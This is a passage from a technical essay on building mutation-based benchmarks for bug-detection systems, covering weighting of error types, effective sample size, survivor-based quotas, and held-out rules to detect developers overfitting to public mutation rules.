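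The 1,300 cases in *WitnessGym* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents must demonstrate bugs in Java projects, cost about $16,500 to construct. About 63 percent of the attempts passed, so each attempt cost roughly $8 and each retained case $13. At $8 per attempt and a survival rate of 10 percent, keeping 300 comparison mutants would cost $24,000. Simple text substitutions are far cheaper, but a comparison mutant would still cost nine times as much as a deletion.

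Weighting keeps all the data and requires no new mutants. If type *k* should have share *q*ₖ, and the system detects *d*ₖ of its *n*ₖ mutants, then

weighted score = Σₖ *q*ₖ × *d*ₖ / *n*ₖ

Each mutant of type *k* therefore has weight *q*ₖ/*n*ₖ. Only the ratios matter, since multiplying all the weights by the same number changes neither the score nor its precision, as *Logistic Regression Equivalent Weights for Survey Inference* (2026) notes for survey data. In the example, the builder can use weights of 1 for deletions, 1.5 for constants and 9 for comparisons. Each type then has a total weight of 900, and A's score is

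(855 × 1 + 480 × 1.5 + 20 × 9) / 2,700 = 65 percent

which is the macro-average over the three types.

### The price of unequal weights

A weighted score depends heavily on the mutants with the largest weights, so it is less precise than the number of mutants suggests. Suppose the results are independent and each has the same variance *v*. If mutant *i* has weight *w*ᵢ, the weighted score has variance

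*v* × Σ *w*ᵢ² / (Σ *w*ᵢ)²

An unweighted average of *m* mutants has variance *v*/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the *effective sample size*, the number of equally weighted mutants that would be just as precise:

*m* = (Σ *w*ᵢ)² / Σ *w*ᵢ²

In the example, this is

2,700² / (900 × 1² + 600 × 1.5² + 100 × 9²) = 704

Substituting *q*ₖ/*n*ₖ for the weights gives a version that needs only the counts and the target mix:

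*m* = 1 / Σₖ (*q*ₖ² / *n*ₖ)

This version shows that weighting all the mutants is always more precise than deleting some of them, because a smaller *n*ₖ can only make the sum larger.

The formula is a planning tool. *balance* (2023), which describes software for reweighting survey samples, points out that it assumes the weights are unrelated to the outcomes. Here they are related, because A does worst on the mutants with the largest weights. For error bars, it is better to add up the variance type by type:

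variance = Σₖ *q*ₖ² × *r*ₖ(1 − *r*ₖ) / *n*ₖ

The table applies both formulas to the three types that have survivors. Its candidate counts leave out the locking rule.

| Remedy | Candidates | Mutants scored | Effective sample size | Standard error of A's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut every type to 100 | 3,000 | 300 | 300 | 2.0 points |
| Fill a quota of 300 per type | 3,833 | 900 | 900 | 1.2 points |
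| Weight the types equally | 3,000 | 1,600 | 704 | 1.5 points |
| Raise comparisons to 300, then weight | 5,000 | 1,800 | 1,473 | 1.0 point |

Weighting raises A's standard error from 0.8 points, for the micro-average, to 1.5 points, but it removes a bias of 19.7 points, so it is clearly worthwhile. It might not be worthwhile if the bias were only a point or two and one error type had very few mutants.

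The last row combines two remedies. Adding 200 comparison mutants to the original 1,600 more than doubles the effective sample size, because that type caused most of the variance. Adding 200 deletions instead would raise it only from 704 to about 720.

If the types count equally and every candidate takes the same effort, a fixed number of candidates gives the most precise estimate when the number of mutants retained for each type is proportional to the square root of its survival rate, rather than equal across types. With 3,833 candidates, that means retaining about 660 deletions, 539 constants and 220 comparisons. With the types weighted equally, this sample has an effective size of 1,137, compared with 900 for equal quotas. Equal quotas do better if most of the effort goes into running the evaluated system on each mutant.

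In *WitnessGym*, one bug type has 688 cases and the other nine have 68 each. Weighting the ten types equally gives an effective sample size of 747. It would be 680 if every type had 68 cases, so the 620 extra cases raise it by only 67. *Sensitivity of weighted least squares estimators to omitted variables* (2025) describes the same effect in regression, where units with weights close to zero are "nearly discarded". The extra cases do have another use, since the builders used that type to vary the length and complexity of the problems.

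### VeriBugBench with equal weights

VeriBugBench's 19 rules have between 7 and 285 mutants each. With equal weights for *K* types, the formula becomes

*m* = *K*² / Σₖ (1/*n*ₖ)

For the counts that Meng and colleagues publish, this is 361/0.4437, or about 814, so the weighted benchmark of 2,608 mutants would be about as precise as one with 814 equally weighted mutants.

The two smallest rules, with 7 and 8 mutants, together have under 1 percent of the mutants but contribute 60 percent of the variance. One mutant from the smallest rule moves the score as much as 41 mutants from the largest rule. Leaving both rules out would raise the effective sample size to 1,644, but the score would no longer cover their errors.

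Making more mutants of these two types would be better. Adding 69 in total would bring each type to 42, as many as the next smallest rule has, and would nearly double the effective sample size, to about 1,616. At the benchmark's overall survival rate of 35 percent, that would take about 200 candidates, though these two rules may have much lower survival rates or too few places left to apply them.

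Grouping the rules into their five families and weighting the families equally hardly helps. The effective sample size is 894, because the port family has only 52 mutants and contributes more than two thirds of the variance.

### Quotas have to count survivors

A quota set before filtering gives each error type the same number of candidates, but the filters then make the counts unequal again. The four-rule example began with exactly 1,000 mutants of every type. VeriBugBench also drew equally for each rule and project before filtering.

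Even a small filter can undo a quota. The plan for STMutants, the industrial-controller dataset, called for at least one mutant per applicable rule category. Fewer than 5 percent of the mutants failed to compile, and Kabir and colleagues replaced each of these with the next candidate from the same program. They also replaced any mutant that at least one reviewer judged equivalent. These replacements kept each program's total at ten, but they didn't have to come from the same category as the mutants they replaced.

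Kabir and colleagues then found that two mutants of a flow-meter program couldn't affect its output on any reachable input. They removed both without replacing them, which left 108 of the 110 mutants. One of the removed mutants replaced an arithmetic operator, and the other inserted or removed an arithmetic operation. Each was the program's only mutant in its category, so the flow meter, previously the only one of the 11 programs with all seven categories, ended with five.

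The overall mix barely changed, with constants and comparisons rising from 70 to 71 percent. But if all seven categories count equally, removing less than 2 percent of the mutants reduces the effective sample size by 7 percent, from 41 to 38, mainly because one category shrank from four mutants to three.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) built *GUITAR-Bench* to test AI agents that look for bugs by clicking through web apps. They wanted the defect categories to match the frequencies in a collection of real bug fixes, and as many defects as possible to show symptoms only on a later screen. Sampling once didn't achieve this, because verification discarded more defects from some groups than from others, and many defects meant to show symptoms later showed them immediately. So they injected defects in rounds, and after each round made more only for the groups that were still short.

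In the final set of 95 defects, every category is within five percentage points of its target. But refilling couldn't make up for a shortage of suitable places to inject defects. Only 8 of the 56 defects that require interaction show up on a later screen, although Wang and colleagues asked for more of these than they expected to get.

A sampler can also adjust after every injection. *MedPRMBench* (2026), a benchmark of errors in medical reasoning, compares each error type's current share with its target share and favours the types furthest below their targets. Every applicable type keeps a small minimum probability of being chosen. BugGen 2.0's penalty has the opposite effect because it makes the system try failing types less often. This kind of target-based sampler will balance the final benchmark only if the current shares count mutants that have passed every filter. If they count candidates,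 the sampler will balance the candidates, but the filters will still skew the final mix.

A builder who knows the survival rates can correct for the filters in advance by drawing type *k* with a weight proportional to *q*ₖ/*s*ₖ. Brancas and colleagues did part of this by hand when they lowered two of LogMorph's weights. To raise cut errors from 1.30 percent of the mutants to the students' 6.93 percent, they would have to draw these errors five to six times as often relative to the others. Many of the extra mutants would probably come from the same few programs, so they would add less information than an equal number from different programs.

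*Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) balances the error types within each seed example, which is a scientific paper. Each paper has three faulty copies, and each copy contains one error of each of four types. Across the three copies, every combination of error type and severity level appears exactly once. The types therefore have equal counts and come from the same papers, which also makes them easier to compare. This design requires flexible rules, so the benchmark defines two or three sub-types for each combination, each with its own condition for when it applies. The sub-types can still be unevenly represented.

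### Bringing back a lost type

Neither quotas nor weights can correct the share of an error type for which the builder can't make any valid mutants. In *OptArgus*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) set a quota of up to 30 cases for each of 83 error types in optimisation models, which are mathematical descriptions of decisions, and the code that solves them. They could construct cases for only 58 types, with an average of 22 cases each, and had none for the other 25.

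The builder then has to change the seed examples, the rule or the filter. For the locking errors, a new test could force two parts of the program to change the same data with the timing that triggers the error. The rule could instead insert a short delay where it removes the lock, which would make the error appear more often. But the delay might reveal the error to an LLM judge that reads the code.

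Suppose a better test reveals 50 of the 1,000 locking errors. If all four types count equally, the effective sample size falls from 704 to 488, even though the benchmark now has 50 more mutants. The benchmark should still include locking errors, because the earlier figure was for a score that omitted a quarter of the target.

Meng and colleagues improved their filter by having GPT-4 write extra test inputs for each hardware design, with guidance on the kinds of errors their rules produce. The original tests for one memory design wrote to and read from address zero 100 times. The new inputs also covered other addresses and simultaneous reads and writes, which raised the number of detectable mutants from 22 to 31 out of 86.

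Across all 45 designs, the number of retained mutants rose from 2,256 to 2,608 with the same candidates. The gain was 28 percent in the larger projects and 6 percent in the small RTLLM designs. Meng and colleagues report the gains by source and not by rule, so it is unclear whether the new inputs raised the counts for the two smallest rules. Changing a filter can also alter the counts of error types that already had enough mutants, so the builder has to recalculate the weights and publish the result as a new version.

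When an LLM writes the errors, the builder can correct the mix by changing its instructions. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) tied its bug generator to a list of defect types, because otherwise the model tends to produce mostly one family, usually faulty checks such as wrong boundaries. The benchmark still left out two types from the classification it used. Function errors require a change to a program's design and documentation errors concern its manuals, so editing a line of code can't produce either.

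### Errors that weighting leaves in place

Weighting can magnify the bias that arises when filters keep only the more visible errors of a type. In the four-rule example, each comparison mutant has a weight of 9, so anything unusual about the 100 that passed the filters has nine times the effect it would have among deletions.

Suppose that 450 of the 900 rejected comparison mutants were real errors that the tests couldn't reach. Suppose also that B, which detects 70 percent of the survivors, would detect only 30 percent of these 450, while A would detect 20 percent of both groups. B's recall on all 550 real comparison errors would then be 37 percent, and its equal-weight score would fall from 75.0 to 64.1 percent. A's score would stay at 65.0 percent, slightly above B's. The weighted results don't reveal this problem, so the builder has to test the rejected mutants with better inputs or have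 people inspect a sample of them.

Another limitation of weighting by the inverse of the survival rate is that it restores the mix of candidates that existed before filtering, which may have included equivalent mutants. If 60 percent of a rule's candidates contain no error, the builder shouldn't give the survivors extra weight to represent that 60 percent.

Weighting also can't correct a bad choice of target mix. With the same 1,600 mutants, the effective sample size is 1,538 for the natural frequencies assumed earlier, 704 for equal weights and 440 for frequency times severity. It would be 1,600 if the builder used the benchmark's own mix as the target. Choosing the target with the highest effective sample size would therefore mean accepting whatever mix the filters left.

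### Held-out rules and public weights

A developer can raise a system's score under any weighting by tuning the system to the benchmark's mutation rules. To check for this, the benchmark's builder can reserve some rules for the final evaluation. Random mutants from a public rule would be a weaker check, because a system could learn the pattern that the rule leaves in the code.

In EduPluginBench, Kadir set aside one of the five rules for each of the eight error types. The full set of checks detected 74.7 percentage points more of the main set of mutants than the conventional checks alone did, and 75.0 points more of 960 mutants made with the set-aside rules.

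This close agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Because the conventional checks catch only security and dependency errors, they were likely to catch errors from two of the eight reserved rules, or 25 percent, and the full set was likely to catch the rest. The reserved rules also had the same author and used the same specifications as the others. The scanner's failure on real Moodle vulnerabilities doesn't show how the full set would perform on real errors, because that test didn't include the specification-based checks.

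Errors made with a different author's rules are harder for a model to detect. For example, the model trained on FormalAlign's six rules found only 5 percent of the errors in FormalRx.

Comparing a system's gains is more informative than comparing its scores, because a held-out rule may be harder than the public ones. If a new version of A raises its recall from 20 to 60 percent on the public comparison rule, but only from 25 to 30 percent on a held-out one, A has probably learned the public rule rather than become much better at finding comparison errors.

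Publishing the weights also lets developers see which improvements would raise the score most. With equal weights, one more point of recall on comparisons adds a third of a point to the score instead of a sixteenth. But an unweighted benchmark also has implicit weights, which anyone can find by counting its mutants. Keeping the weights secret would mainly make the score harder to interpret. If the weights reflect what users need, tuning a system to them is good as long as the system also improves on real errors.

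Publishing the weights does more harm when a few mutants carry a large weight. If VeriBugBench's 19 rules were weighted equally, a developer could gain up to 10.5 points by memorising the 15 mutants of the two smallest rules. Memorising them would add at most 0.6 points to the micro-average. The builder can keep extra mutants of those rules private or limit the weight of any single mutant, although a limit moves the score away from its target mix.

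A builder who chooses the weights after seeing the results can often choose the winner, as the reversals between A and B show. Kadir fixed the severity weights before the final evaluation and then tried alternatives. None changed a decision, which was to be expected because the checks had caught every faulty plugin in that evaluation. When systems are imperfect, a builder can fix several plausible sets of weights in advance and publish the ranking under each, so that readers can see whether the winner depends on the choice.
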